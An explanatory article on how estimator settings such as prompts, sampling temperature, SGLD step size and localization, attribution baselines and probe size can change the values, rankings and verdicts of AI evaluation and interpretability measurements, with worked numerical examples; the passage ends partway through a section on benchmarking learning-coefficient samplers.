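# How Estimator Settings Change the Findings of Interpretability and Evaluation Metrics

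## What estimator settings are and when a finding depends on them

Researchers describe AI models with numbers, such as the share of exam questions a language model answers correctly, the rate at which it complies with harmful requests, the contribution of one internal component to an answer, or the effective complexity of a trained network. A procedure produces each number, and someone must choose its details before it can run, such as the wording of a question or the step size of a sampling algorithm. In statistics, the quantity researchers want to know is called the *estimand*, and the procedure that estimates it from data is the *estimator*. A *setting*, or estimator hyperparameter, is any choice that the estimator requires but the estimand does not determine.

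Two careful teams can measure the same model with different but defensible settings and publish different numbers. The difference is often harmless, but sometimes it leads them to disagree about which of two models is safer or whether a network contains a certain mechanism.

Many studies never state their estimand, the quantity they are trying to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* (Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, 2021) urged social scientists to define this quantity in terms that exist "outside of any statistical model" before discussing how to estimate it. Without that definition, nobody can tell whether changing a setting has made the estimate less accurate or changed which quantity is being estimated.

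### From a model to a percentage

An evaluator might test a language model's knowledge of biology with 200 questions, each with four options. A prompt template adds instructions to each question and labels the options A to D. The model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score *z*, and software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. The software then draws a token according to these probabilities, using a random seed to determine the draws. At a temperature near zero, it picks the top-scoring token almost every time, while higher temperatures make other tokens more likely. An extraction rule finds a letter in the completed reply, and the software compares it with the answer key. If 146 letters match, the evaluator reports 73%.

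An evaluation score depends on the model, the template, the temperature, the seed and the extraction rule. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) gives a formula for evaluation with three steps, each of which involves choices: selecting items, scoring the model on each and aggregating the scores. The paper is mainly about improving the selection and the aggregation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls the full set of operating procedures an "evaluation protocol". In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) concludes that an AI agent's score describes a whole configuration of model, prompts, tools, stopping rule and budget. A claim about the model alone needs further evidence, for example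 from several models that each run with several sets of tools.

Even with every setting fixed, 73% can estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the exact questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The best estimate may be about 73% for both, but the uncertainty differs because only the estimate of generalized accuracy has to allow for chance in which questions ended up in the test.

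### Numerical and definitional settings

A *numerical setting* affects only how accurately an estimator answers a fixed question. The seed and the number of repeated runs are simple examples. Suppose that the model in the example always gets 106 of the questions right, never gets 14 of them right, and gets each of the other 80 right half the time. Its expected score is 146 out of 200. Each of the 80 uncertain questions adds a variance of 1/4, so the total varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 questions, which is 2.2 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.7 points. More runs would shrink the error in benchmark accuracy towards zero, but the error in generalized accuracy starts at about 3.1 points with a single run and never falls below about 2.2, however often the evaluator repeats the same 200 questions.

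Other numerical settings cause bias instead of scatter. A sampler with too large a step can give nearly the same wrong number on every run, and a smaller step fixes this. Whether the setting causes scatter or bias, the sensitivity is measurement error. As a rough test, a setting is numerical if unlimited computing power would make the choice irrelevant.

A *definitional setting* fails that test because it changes what the procedure measures. If the evaluator removes the four options and asks for the answer in free text, the score will probably drop. No number of repeats will make the two formats' scores converge, because recognising the right option and producing the answer unaided are different abilities.

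Metrology, the science of measurement, has dealt with the same problem for physical quantities. It calls the quantity someone intends to measure the "measurand". In the field's international vocabulary, the *measurand* entry by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) uses a steel rod as an example. If the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C and the room is at 23 °C, even a perfect reading gives the length at 23 °C instead. *Definitional uncertainty* is the vocabulary's term for the uncertainty that comes from limited detail in a measurand's definition, and JCGM treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. "How well the model knows biology" is a definition with very little detail, so its definitional uncertainty is large. The analogy is imperfect because physicists know how steel expands and can correct the reading to 20 °C, but nobody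 has a comparable formula for converting a score under one prompt into the score under another.

In *Augur* (2026), changing only the prompt raised one model's accuracy on the same cases from 0% to 73%. The researchers concluded that the low-scoring prompt tested compliance with an output format rather than judgment.

Some settings, such as temperature, fall between the two kinds. Lowering the temperature can reduce noise. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), single runs matched the verdict of five runs less often as temperature rose. But lowering it also changes the behaviour under study. For example, a model that gives the right option a probability of 40% and each wrong option 20% at temperature one will answer correctly every time at temperature zero.

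The number of attempts can similarly affect more than sample size, depending on how the evaluator combines the attempts. With four tries per question, the example model has a mean accuracy of 73%. Counting a question as solved if at least one try succeeds gives 90.5%, since each uncertain question then passes with probability 15/16. Requiring all four tries to succeed gives 55.5%. Someone worried about what a model could do for a persistent attacker may want the 90.5%, and someone who has to rely on the model every day may want the 55.5%.

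Whether the extraction rule has made an error also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the rule misses a correct "B" because the model wrote a full sentence, the miss is an error when the evaluator wanted to measure knowledge, but a correct finding when the answers feed into other software that accepts only a bare letter.

So the classification of a setting depends on the estimand, and an evaluator can change the classification by redefining the estimand. If the estimand is average accuracy over all reasonable templates, a single template is one draw from a population, and the differences between templates are sampling error that using more templates would reduce. This redefinition is legitimate, but it requires a defensible list of reasonable templates, and people may disagree about the list. Multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible combination of settings and reports all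 the results, depends on a similar list.

Evaluators do not control every setting. Most providers do not let users set a random seed, according to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), and setting one does not guarantee identical outputs. In the tests for *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the endpoints for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected the requested temperature, so both models ran at their providers' defaults. Outputs can vary even at temperature zero because of how providers batch requests.

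### Value, order and verdict

A setting can change the *value* of a measurement, the *order* of the models or components being compared, or a *verdict* such as pass or fail, present or absent. It can change some of these without changing the others. The following scores are invented percentages, and we assume that each averages enough runs to remove the effect of chance.

| Answer format | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
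|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 81 | 76 | +5 |
| Digits | 74 | 69 | +5 |
| Free text | 62 | 55 | +7 |

The values move by about 20 points, yet A leads under every format. The next pair moves much less.

| Answer format | Model C | Model D | C minus D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 78 | 75 | +3 |
| Digits | 74 | 76 | −2 |
| Free text | 71 | 74 | −3 |

No score here shifts by more than seven points, but the order reverses. If a model must score at least 60 to pass, models C and D pass under all three formats, even though their order depends on the format. Model B ranks below A in every format, but it passes with letters and digits and fails with free text.

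Each score in such a table is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the model, an effect of the setting, and an interaction specific to that model under that setting. Subtracting one model's score from another's under the same setting cancels the setting effect, so a format that lowers every model's score equally cannot change their order. Only the interaction can, and only if it outweighs the gap between the models. The size of a change in scores is therefore poor evidence for or against a *reversal*, a change in the sign or order of a comparison that settings alone cause. The same reasoning applies to rankings of input features or parts of a network.

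With real data, rankings can also change by chance, so two nearly tied models swapping places between runs is not evidence that a setting matters. Huang's running example is a pair of submissions to SWE-bench, a test in which AI agents fix problems in software projects. They solved 396 and 394 of 500 tasks (79.2% and 78.8%). Giving every code repository equal weight would measure something different from the same records. With either weighting, Huang names a winner only if the uncertainty interval for the difference excludes zero and the gap reaches a practical margin, by default two points.

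### Four families of measurement

*Sampling-based* measures use samples of the parameters around a trained model. The local learning coefficient (LLC) gauges a model's effective complexity by how fast the volume of nearby parameters with low loss (training error) shrinks as the loss limit falls. Researchers estimate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which samples parameters by taking noisy gradient steps near the trained model. They must choose the size and number of steps.

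In *probing*, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on a network's internal activations to find out what information they carry, such as the length of a sentence or the grammatical category of a word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. The size of the probe matters here because a large probe may learn the task by itself.

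*Attribution and patching* assign credit for an output. Attribution scores how much each input feature, component or training example contributes. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that some of these calculations need a baseline, a reference input that stands for a feature's absence. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input to measure a component's causal effect. Researchers use it to find circuits, the subsets of components and connections that they say carry out a behaviour. The components may be features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that different methods can give conflicting explanations for the same model and input.

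*Benchmarks* measure a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Most of their settings are in the harness, the software that prompts the model, runs the test and scores the answers. When there is no answer key, another language model often acts as the judge, and its prompt and temperature are settings too.

### Measures of agreement

Checking whether a finding holds when a setting changes means comparing the results from each setting. The right measure for this comparison depends on whether the results are sets, rankings or scores.

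For sets, the *Jaccard index* divides the size of the overlap by the size of the union. If one search for a circuit returns components {a, b, c, d, e} and another returns {b, c, d, e, f}, they share four of six distinct components, so the index is 4/6, or 0.67. The index should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which is higher for larger sets. Two random picks of 80 components from 100 would also score about 0.67, while two random picks of five from the same 100 would score about 0.03.

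*Rank correlation* measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. Spearman's version takes the difference *d* between each item's two ranks and computes 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)) for *n* items. *CLPIPS* (2026), a paper on image similarity, gives an example with four items whose rank differences are 0, −2, 1 and 1. The squares sum to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Kendall's version counts pairs instead. In this example, four of the six pairs keep their order and two do not, which gives (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Both versions depend only on order, so a setting that lowers every model's score by 20 points leaves them at 1. A high value can also hide a change at the top, since Spearman's correlation is still 0.99 if the first two models in a list of ten swap places.

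For scores, the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between the items. Suppose a judge grades three answers twice, giving the first 8 and 6, the second 5 and 5, and the third 2 and 4. The averages are 7, 5 and 3, with a variance of 4. The two grades of the same answer have a variance of 1.33 on average, and averaging them halves this to 0.67. Stable differences account for the remaining 3.33 of the 4, so the ICC is 3.33/(3.33 + 1.33), or 0.71, for a single grade and 3.33/4, or 0.83, for the average of both. The same method works for machine graders. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats five runs of one AI grader as if they were five human raters.

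The choice of ICC variant is also a setting. If one judge scores three items 3, 5 and 7 and a second judge scores them 1, 3 and 5, the rank correlation is 1 and so is the "consistency" form of the ICC. The "absolute agreement" form counts the constant two-point gap as disagreement and gives 0.67. For this reason *OmniaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, pairs absolute-agreement ICC with Spearman's correlation when comparing judges. Common scales also label ICC values differently, so 0.71 is "moderate" on Koo and Li's scale and "good" on Cicchetti's. The same noise produces a lower ICC when the items are nearly alike, so a low ICC does not always mean a noisy instrument.

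### Stable averages over changing items

The biology test also shows that an average can hold steady while individual answers change. Each of the 80 uncertain questions has an even chance of changing between two runs, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so about 40 questions, a fifth of the test, will change. Roughly half the changes go each way and they mostly cancel, so the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of only 6.3 questions, or about three points. A longer test would have a steadier average, but its individual answers would be no more reliable. With 2,000 questions in the same mix, about 400 would change, and the totals would typically differ by one point.

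The changes cancel only if they go in both directions more or less independently. An extraction rule that misses every answer written as a full sentence changes the scores on all the affected questions in the same direction, and a longer test does not cancel those changes.

Two tasks can also have the same average score when their results vary in different ways. In data that NIST analysed, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, word problems about simple tables and questions about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, and performance differed more between questions. On the logic problems, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. Someone who wants only the average can treat the two tasks alike, but someone studying the failures needs to know which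 task they came from, because a list of failed logic problems is more likely to change when the test is run again.

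## What mathematics predicts about sensitivity to settings

Small examples with exact answers can show how much a setting should matter before anyone measures a real model. In all four families of measurement, changing a setting can reverse the finding even in an example that needs only simple arithmetic.

### The learning coefficient and its estimator

A trained network corresponds to a point *w*₀ in a space with one dimension for each parameter. Moving away from this point usually raises the loss, but in some directions the loss hardly changes. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, gave the LLC a precise definition. Let δ be the most by which a nearby parameter's loss may exceed the loss at *w*₀. If *w*₀ is a local minimum, the volume of such parameters shrinks roughly as δ^λ when δ goes to zero, and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The exact law has an extra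 logarithmic factor, which changes more slowly than any power of δ.)

With two parameters and a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂², the low-loss region is a disc of area πδ, so λ is 1. With a loss of *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, the region is a cross with long arms, and its area shrinks only as δ^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A lower λ means that more of the nearby parameters work about equally well. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, a direction adds 1/2 to λ if the loss rises quadratically along it, 1/4 if the loss rises as a fourth power, and nothing if the loss is flat.

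Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from samples. They give each point *w* a probability proportional to exp(−*n*β*L*(*w*) − (γ/2)|*w* − *w*₀|²), where *L* is the average loss on *n* training examples. The estimate is

*n*β × (average loss of the sampled parameters − loss at *w*₀).

The *inverse temperature* *n*β controls how strongly the samples favour low loss. The *localization* γ pulls them towards *w*₀ to keep them from drifting along the flat directions into other parts of the landscape. To draw the samples, SGLD starts at *w*₀. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, moves by ε/2 times the sum of −*n*β × gradient and γ(*w*₀ − *w*), and adds Gaussian noise of variance ε to every parameter. The step size ε therefore affects both the length of each move and the amount of noise.

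The original estimator fixes β at 1/log *n*, so *n*β is about 8,700 for 100,000 examples. Later studies chose much smaller values because the sampler behaves better with them. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used *n*β = 30 with γ = 0.01. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give *n*β = 10 and γ = 300 for experiments on the language model Pythia-6.9B. They justify choosing β freely with a theorem by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. The theorem allows any β proportional to 1/log *n* as *n* grows without limit, but the choice can matter a great deal when *n* is finite.

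### Bias in a single direction

Suppose that the loss rises by ½μ*u*² when one parameter moves a distance *u* from its trained value, so μ is the curvature. The true contribution of this direction to the LLC is 1/2. Write *h* for *n*βμ. The sampling distribution is then proportional to exp(−½(*h* + γ)*u*²), which is a Gaussian with variance 1/(*h* + γ). The average excess loss is ½μ times this variance, and multiplying by *n*β gives an estimate of

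½ × *h*/(*h* + γ).

Localization multiplies the direction's true value by *h*/(*h* + γ). The direction counts for 95% of its true value if *h* is 19 times γ, and for half if they are equal. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) shows that the contributions of several directions add up for any quadratic loss.

The ratio γ/(*n*β) therefore acts as a threshold. Directions with curvature well above it count almost fully toward the estimate, while much flatter ones add almost nothing. The threshold is 300/10 = 30 for the Pythia-6.9B settings and 0.01/30, or about 0.0003, for those in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, which is 90,000 times lower. The networks differ in size and weight scale, so neither choice is necessarily wrong, but equal estimates from the two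 sets of experiments would not imply equal complexity.

A finite step size causes an error in the opposite direction. With γ = 0, each SGLD step multiplies *u* by 1 − ε*h*/2 and then adds noise of variance ε. The long-run variance *v* satisfies *v* = (1 − ε*h*/2)²*v* + ε, so *v* = 1/(*h*(1 − ε*h*/4)) instead of 1/*h*. The estimate is therefore too high by a factor of 1/(1 − ε*h*/4), an excess of 11% at ε*h* = 0.4. At ε*h* = 2, each step returns the parameter to its trained value and then adds noise of variance 2/*h*, twice the correct variance, so the estimate is also twice the correct value. When ε*h* is 4 or more, the variance never settles.

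These two errors can cancel, so a correct estimate does not prove that each setting is harmless. If *h* = 3 and γ = 1, localization cuts the contribution from 0.5 to 0.375. When both settings apply, the step-size factor becomes 1/(1 − ε(*h* + γ)/4), and a step size of ε = 0.25 brings the contribution back to exactly 0.5.

Chains that are too short cause underestimates, since SGLD starts at *w*₀, where the excess loss is zero, and needs time to spread out. Ji and colleagues give a formula for the average over a whole run on a quadratic loss. Chen and Murfet list step sizes of 0.0001 and 0.00001 and chains of 100 steps for Pythia-6.9B. For a direction of low curvature, the formula implies that the average over such a chain reaches 68% of its long-run value with the larger step and 13% with the smaller one. Reducing the step size without lengthening the chain can therefore make the underestimate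 worse. Discarding the early samples would reduce the shortfall.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure* chose a step size by running the estimator over a grid of values for ε and *n*β and looking for a plateau, a range in which the estimate did not depend on ε. The formulas predict a plateau when the chains are long enough and ε*h* is far below 4 in every direction. However, the localization factor *h*/(*h* + γ) does not contain ε, so an estimate can stay constant as ε changes and still be far too low. Step size and chain length are numerical settings, because using smaller steps and longer chains together removes the errors that come from them, but no amount of extra sampling removes the effect of γ. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) makes a similar distinction, calling the localization radius a "scale index" and the total chain length a "consistency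 control".

### A reversal from temperature alone

Consider two models measured with γ = 1 and a step size small enough that its effect is negligible. Model A has ten directions of curvature 1, so its true LLC is 5. Model B has four directions of curvature 100, so its true LLC is 2. All other directions in both models are flat.

| *n*β | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.82 |
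| 0.65 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 2.00 |

B looks four times as complex as A at the lowest *n*β in the table, and less than half as complex at the highest. As *n*β goes to zero, each direction contributes about *n*βμ/(2γ), so the estimate becomes proportional to total curvature, which is 10 for A and 400 for B. As *n*β grows, the estimate approaches half the number of curved directions. The estimate depends only on the ratio of *n*β to γ, so raising γ to 1,000 at *n*β = 100 would reproduce the first row.

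Keeping the sampler's settings constant is the usual advice for comparing estimates, and it is sensible, but the order of the estimates can still depend on which settings are chosen. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varies the sampler settings on the same trained model, finds a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate, and concludes that constant settings are vital for comparisons. Lau and colleagues also use the same settings throughout each set of experiments. Every row of the table compares A and B under identical settings, yet A is more complex in some rows and B in others. A claim about which is more complex therefore needs either the same result over a range of *n*β and γ or a reason to prefer one value.

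In this example a high enough *n*β always gives the right order, because raising *n*β reduces the bias from localization. But the formula assumes that *w*₀ is exactly at a minimum, and raising *n*β magnifies the error when it isn't. Suppose that training stopped 0.2 away from the minimum in a direction of curvature 1, and let γ = 0. The estimate is then ½ − *n*β × 0.02, which is 0.48 at *n*β = 1 but −1.5 at *n*β = 100, although a true LLC is never negative.

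Chen and Murfet think a trained language model's parameters are unlikely to be a local minimum of the loss on the full data distribution. They suggest that the estimator measures a coarser loss landscape. In their theory, the data consist of patterns called modes, ordered by strength, and common pairs of neighbouring tokens are strong modes. They prove, under technical conditions, that LLC estimates barely respond to modes below some cutoff. Raising the inverse temperature β moves the cutoff so that rarer token pairs start to count towards the model's complexity, so they call β a "resolution dial". If they are right, temperature is at least partly a definitional setting, because it determines how much detail in the data the measured complexity reflects.

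The conditions of their theorem are quite restrictive, though. One of them requires *n*β times an upper bound on the curvature to be below γ. That means *h* < γ in every direction, so by the localization formula each quadratic direction contributes less than half its true value. For the Pythia-6.9B settings, the curvature bound would have to be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of it for large transformers, but cite an estimate of 150 for the largest curvature in a small image network.

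### Baselines and replacement values

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method divides a model's output among the input features. The user chooses a baseline input *x*′, and the method follows a straight line from *x*′ to the actual input *x*. Feature *i* receives

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα,

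which is the change in the feature times the average sensitivity of the output to that feature along the line. The attributions always sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

The function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ has an output of 6 at the input (2, 3). The straight line from the baseline (1, 0) to this input passes through the points (1 + α, 3α). The sensitivity to *x*₁ is *x*₂, which averages 1.5 along the line, and *x*₁ changes by 1, so its attribution is 1.5. The sensitivity to *x*₂ is *x*₁, which also averages 1.5, but *x*₂ changes by 3, so its attribution is 4.5. Other baselines give different attributions for the same output.

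| Baseline | Attribution to *x*₁ | Attribution to *x*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The function outputs zero at all three baselines, so a rule such as "choose a baseline with a neutral output" would not determine which feature matters more. The reversal can also occur without multiplication. For *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ at the same input, the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of 2 and 3, while (0, 2) gives 2 and 1. An attribution explains the difference between the input and the baseline, so changing the baseline changes what is being explained.

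Integrated gradients also has a numerical setting, the number of points at which software evaluates the gradient to approximate the integral. With ten evenly spaced points that include the start of the line but not the end, the baseline (1, 0) gives attributions of 1.35 and 4.35. These sum to 5.7 instead of the 6 that completeness requires, which reveals the approximation error. Using a thousand points almost eliminates it. The completeness check can't help choose a baseline, because every baseline passes it.

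In activation patching, the replacement value serves as the baseline. Suppose a component adds 5 to the model's output on every test input. Replacing its activation with zero lowers the output by 5, so the component looks important, but replacing it with its average over the test inputs changes nothing, so the component looks irrelevant. Ji and colleagues construct a version in which the component also carries information about context that is constant in the test data but varies in richer data. Replacing the activation with its average then has no effect on the test data but does have one on the richer data.

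The result also depends on which components a researcher removes together. Ji and colleagues use the function *a* + *b* − *ab* with *a* = *b* = 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if only one variable is set to 0, but it falls to 0 if both are. A researcher who tested one variable at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

### What a probe can measure

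*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) argues that researchers estimating mutual information should use the best probe they can train, even if it is so large that it might learn the task by itself. Let *T* be a property such as a word's grammatical category, and let *R* be the network's activations. The mutual information *I*(*T*; *R*) is the reduction in uncertainty about *T* from knowing *R*. A probe's expected log loss on new data cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains once *R* is known, so subtracting the loss from the initial uncertainty gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe has a lower expected loss, which makes the bound tighter.

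This estimand cannot distinguish between layers in the way most researchers want. A network computes *R* from the input sentence *S*, and by the data-processing inequality, computation cannot add information about *T*, so *I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*). If different sentences always produce different activations, the two quantities are equal. An unrestricted probe with unlimited data would then find the same amount of information in every layer, including the layers of a network with random weights.

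Untrained networks retain information that even simple probes can read. Ji and colleagues gave sequences of nested brackets to Pythia-1B, a smaller model from the same family as Pythia-6.9B. Before training, a linear probe on its second layer explained 86% of the variance in nesting depth. For the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, a probe explained only 3% of the variance before training and 68% afterwards. A high probe score for nesting depth would therefore not be evidence that training had taught the model to track depth.

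*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) defines an estimand that depends on the probe by design. For a chosen family of probes, *usable information* is how much access to *R* lowers the best log loss the probes can achieve. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information, because a layer may rearrange information into a form the probes can read.

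Suppose one layer stores two random bits, and the property we want to measure is whether they differ. The next layer compares the bits and stores the answer, but makes a mistake 10% of the time. The table shows how much information about the property, in bits, a logistic regression probe and an unrestricted probe can extract from each layer.

| Layer | Logistic regression | Unrestricted probe |
|---|---|---|
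| Two original bits | 0 | 1 |
| Answer with 10% errors | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Logistic regression extracts no information about the answer from the first layer because neither bit, nor any weighted sum of the two, lowers its expected loss. An unrestricted probe can compare the bits and recover the answer perfectly. The layer with more information is therefore the later one under logistic regression and the earlier one under the unrestricted probe. Both results are correct because the probes measure different quantities.

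The size of the probe therefore affects how accurately mutual information is estimated, whereas it is part of the definition of usable information. Researchers who measure usable information need to justify their chosen family of probes, for example by arguing that later layers read activations in a roughly linear way, and critics can dispute that argument. Under either theory, a large probe can still memorise a small training set, a problem that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address by experiment.

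### Repeated tries and selected prompts

If a model complies with a harmful request on 2% of tries, and the tries are independent, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of complying at least once in 50 tries. A small error in the single-try rate produces a much larger error in this result. A rate of 1% gives 39%, and a rate of 3% gives 78%. An estimate of 2% from 200 tries has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the data would be compatible with all three rates.

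The average single-try compliance rate across requests is not enough to calculate how many requests will succeed over repeated tries. Two models can both average 2% on a single try but differ widely over 50. If one has a 2% chance of complying with any request on each try, at least one of 50 independent tries will succeed for about 64% of requests. If the other always complies with 2% of requests and never with the rest, 50 tries will still succeed for only 2%.

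Changing the number of tries can reverse which of two models looks safer. Suppose model E has a 2% chance of complying with any request on each try, while model F always complies with 5% of requests and always refuses the rest. On a single try, E looks safer, at 2% against 5%. But E will have complied at least once with about 6% of requests after three tries and 64% after 50, while F stays at 5%, so F is safer against a persistent attacker.

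Choosing the best of several results causes another kind of distortion. Suppose 12 prompts are equally good and their measured scores vary by chance around the same average with a standard deviation of two points, which is close to the run-to-run scatter in the 200-question biology test. The highest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will look about 3.3 points better than average. With 100 prompts, the expected gap is five points.

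Now suppose that one developer tries 12 prompts and reports the best score, while a competitor tries only one. Even if the first developer's model is really two points worse, it will come out ahead about 70% of the time. Running the chosen prompt again on new questions would remove the part of the gain that came from luck. If some prompts do suit the model better, part of the gain will remain. The new score is a valid estimate of performance with a tuned prompt, which is a different estimand from performance with a typical prompt.

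### What the formulas leave open

The examples prove that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. Only experiments can show how often trained networks combine features in ways that make the baseline matter, and whether the prompts in real use affect some models more than others.

Ji and colleagues examined whether a real model lies in the range where the settings have large effects on the LLC estimate. They measured the curvature of 144 components of Pythia-1B (attention heads and MLP blocks) at 154 points during training. They found no gap between large and near-zero curvatures. With such a gap, the estimate would reach a plateau as *n*β increased, as it does for models A and B. Over part of the range they examined, each tenfold increase in the ratio of *n*β to γ multiplied the quadratic estimate by about four.

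The choice between total curvature and a count of directions also affected a finding about the 26 components in the bracket-matching circuit. Changes in total curvature during training tracked changes in causal importance, with a median correlation of 0.56, but for the count at a high *n*β, the correlation was only 0.09. The two figures are not fully comparable because the second also adjusts for total curvature. The study covers a single model and a synthetic task.

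Ji and colleagues confirmed that the quadratic approximation is very accurate close to the trained parameters. When they randomly displaced the weights by 2.5% of their typical size, the average loss was typically within 0.04% of the prediction. But SGLD moved farther away than that. With the reference software's standard settings, γ = 100 and *n*β = 636, none of their 48 chains ended in the region where the model's predictions were nearly unchanged. Keeping a chain there would have required γ of about 700,000, and at that strength the loss barely affects where the samples go, so they provide little information about the network. The exact formulas therefore describe a region that practical samplers of this kind may leave.

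SGLD may not converge when the loss has degenerate minima, where it is flatter than a parabola in some directions. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that existing convergence guarantees limit how fast the gradient can grow, typically to no faster than linearly with distance. Losses with degenerate minima often break this condition. For a loss of *u*⁴, one step without noise takes *u* to *u*(1 − 2ε*n*β*u*²). If ε*n*β = 0.01, a sampler at *u* = 9 moves back towards the minimum, but one at *u* = 11 jumps to about −16, then 61, then −4,400. A smaller step size ε increases the distance at which the sampler starts to diverge, but random noise can still eventually carry a chain past it.

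The same problem arises in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that with *N* layers the loss is a polynomial of degree 2*N*, so any such network with more than one layer violates the usual assumptions. The theory of the estimator also has a gap, because Watanabe's theorem applies to samples from a bounded neighbourhood, and the Gaussian pull towards *w*₀ imposes no boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the localized version still estimates the LLC under certain conditions on γ, but they leave the conditions and the proof to future work. Samplers nevertheless recover known LLCs in some deep linear networks, and Hitchcock and Hoogland regard why they succeed as an open theoretical problem.

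## Sampling estimates of model complexity tested against known answers

Nobody can check an LLC estimate for an ordinary trained network, because the only known exact method, an algebraic procedure called resolution of singularities, is intractable for most models. Deep linear networks are an exception, so Hitchcock and Hoogland used them to build a benchmark with known LLCs. They measured how the error in five samplers' estimates changed with step size.

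### Where the exact values come from

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. But many combinations of matrices have the same product, and the LLC depends on which combination training has reached.

A linear network with two 2 × 2 weight matrices has eight parameters. Suppose its correct output is always zero. In one solution, the second matrix is zero and the first is invertible. Any small change to the second matrix raises the loss, while the four entries of the first can move freely. The four directions that raise the loss contribute 1/2 each, so the LLC is 2. In another solution, both matrices are zero. A five-dimensional family of solutions, in which each matrix has rank one, comes arbitrarily close to this point. The LLC is half the number of remaining dimensions, or 3/2. Both networks compute the same function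 with the same loss, so a sampler can distinguish them only by the shape of the loss nearby.

In deep linear networks, the LLC always equals half the number of dimensions outside the largest nearby family of solutions. In other networks it can be lower than that, so the benchmark covers only some of the ways a minimum can be degenerate.

A formula by the mathematician Miki Aoyagi gives the LLC at the most degenerate solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland applied it to networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to about 100 million parameters, with up to 40 layers. For less degenerate solutions, they had to solve a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited that part of the study to networks of about 10,000 parameters.

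Each estimate came from one chain of 50,000 steps, with the first 90% discarded. The runs used a million training examples, γ = 1 and the original β of 1/log *n*, so *n*β was about 72,000. By the localization formula, a quadratic direction would lose half its value only if its curvature were as low as 0.00001. The benchmark therefore tests step size under weak localization and gives little guidance on choosing γ.

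### Accuracy and step size

Plain SGLD uses the same step size for every parameter. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, a technique called preconditioning. AdamSGLD also averages the gradient over recent steps. SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum and friction to the sampler, and SGNHT adjusts the friction during the run.

The formulas for quadratic losses suggest why preconditioning might help. Suppose that *h*, the curvature times *n*β, is 10,000 in one direction and 1 in another. Plain SGLD needs a step size of 0.00004 to limit the overestimate in the steep direction to 11%. The average excess loss in the shallow direction then takes about 25,000 steps, half the length of a chain in the benchmark, to reach 63% of its long-run value. A much larger step would make the steep direction unstable. Preconditioning allows small steps in the steep direction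 and large steps in the shallow one, at least when the directions line up with individual parameters.

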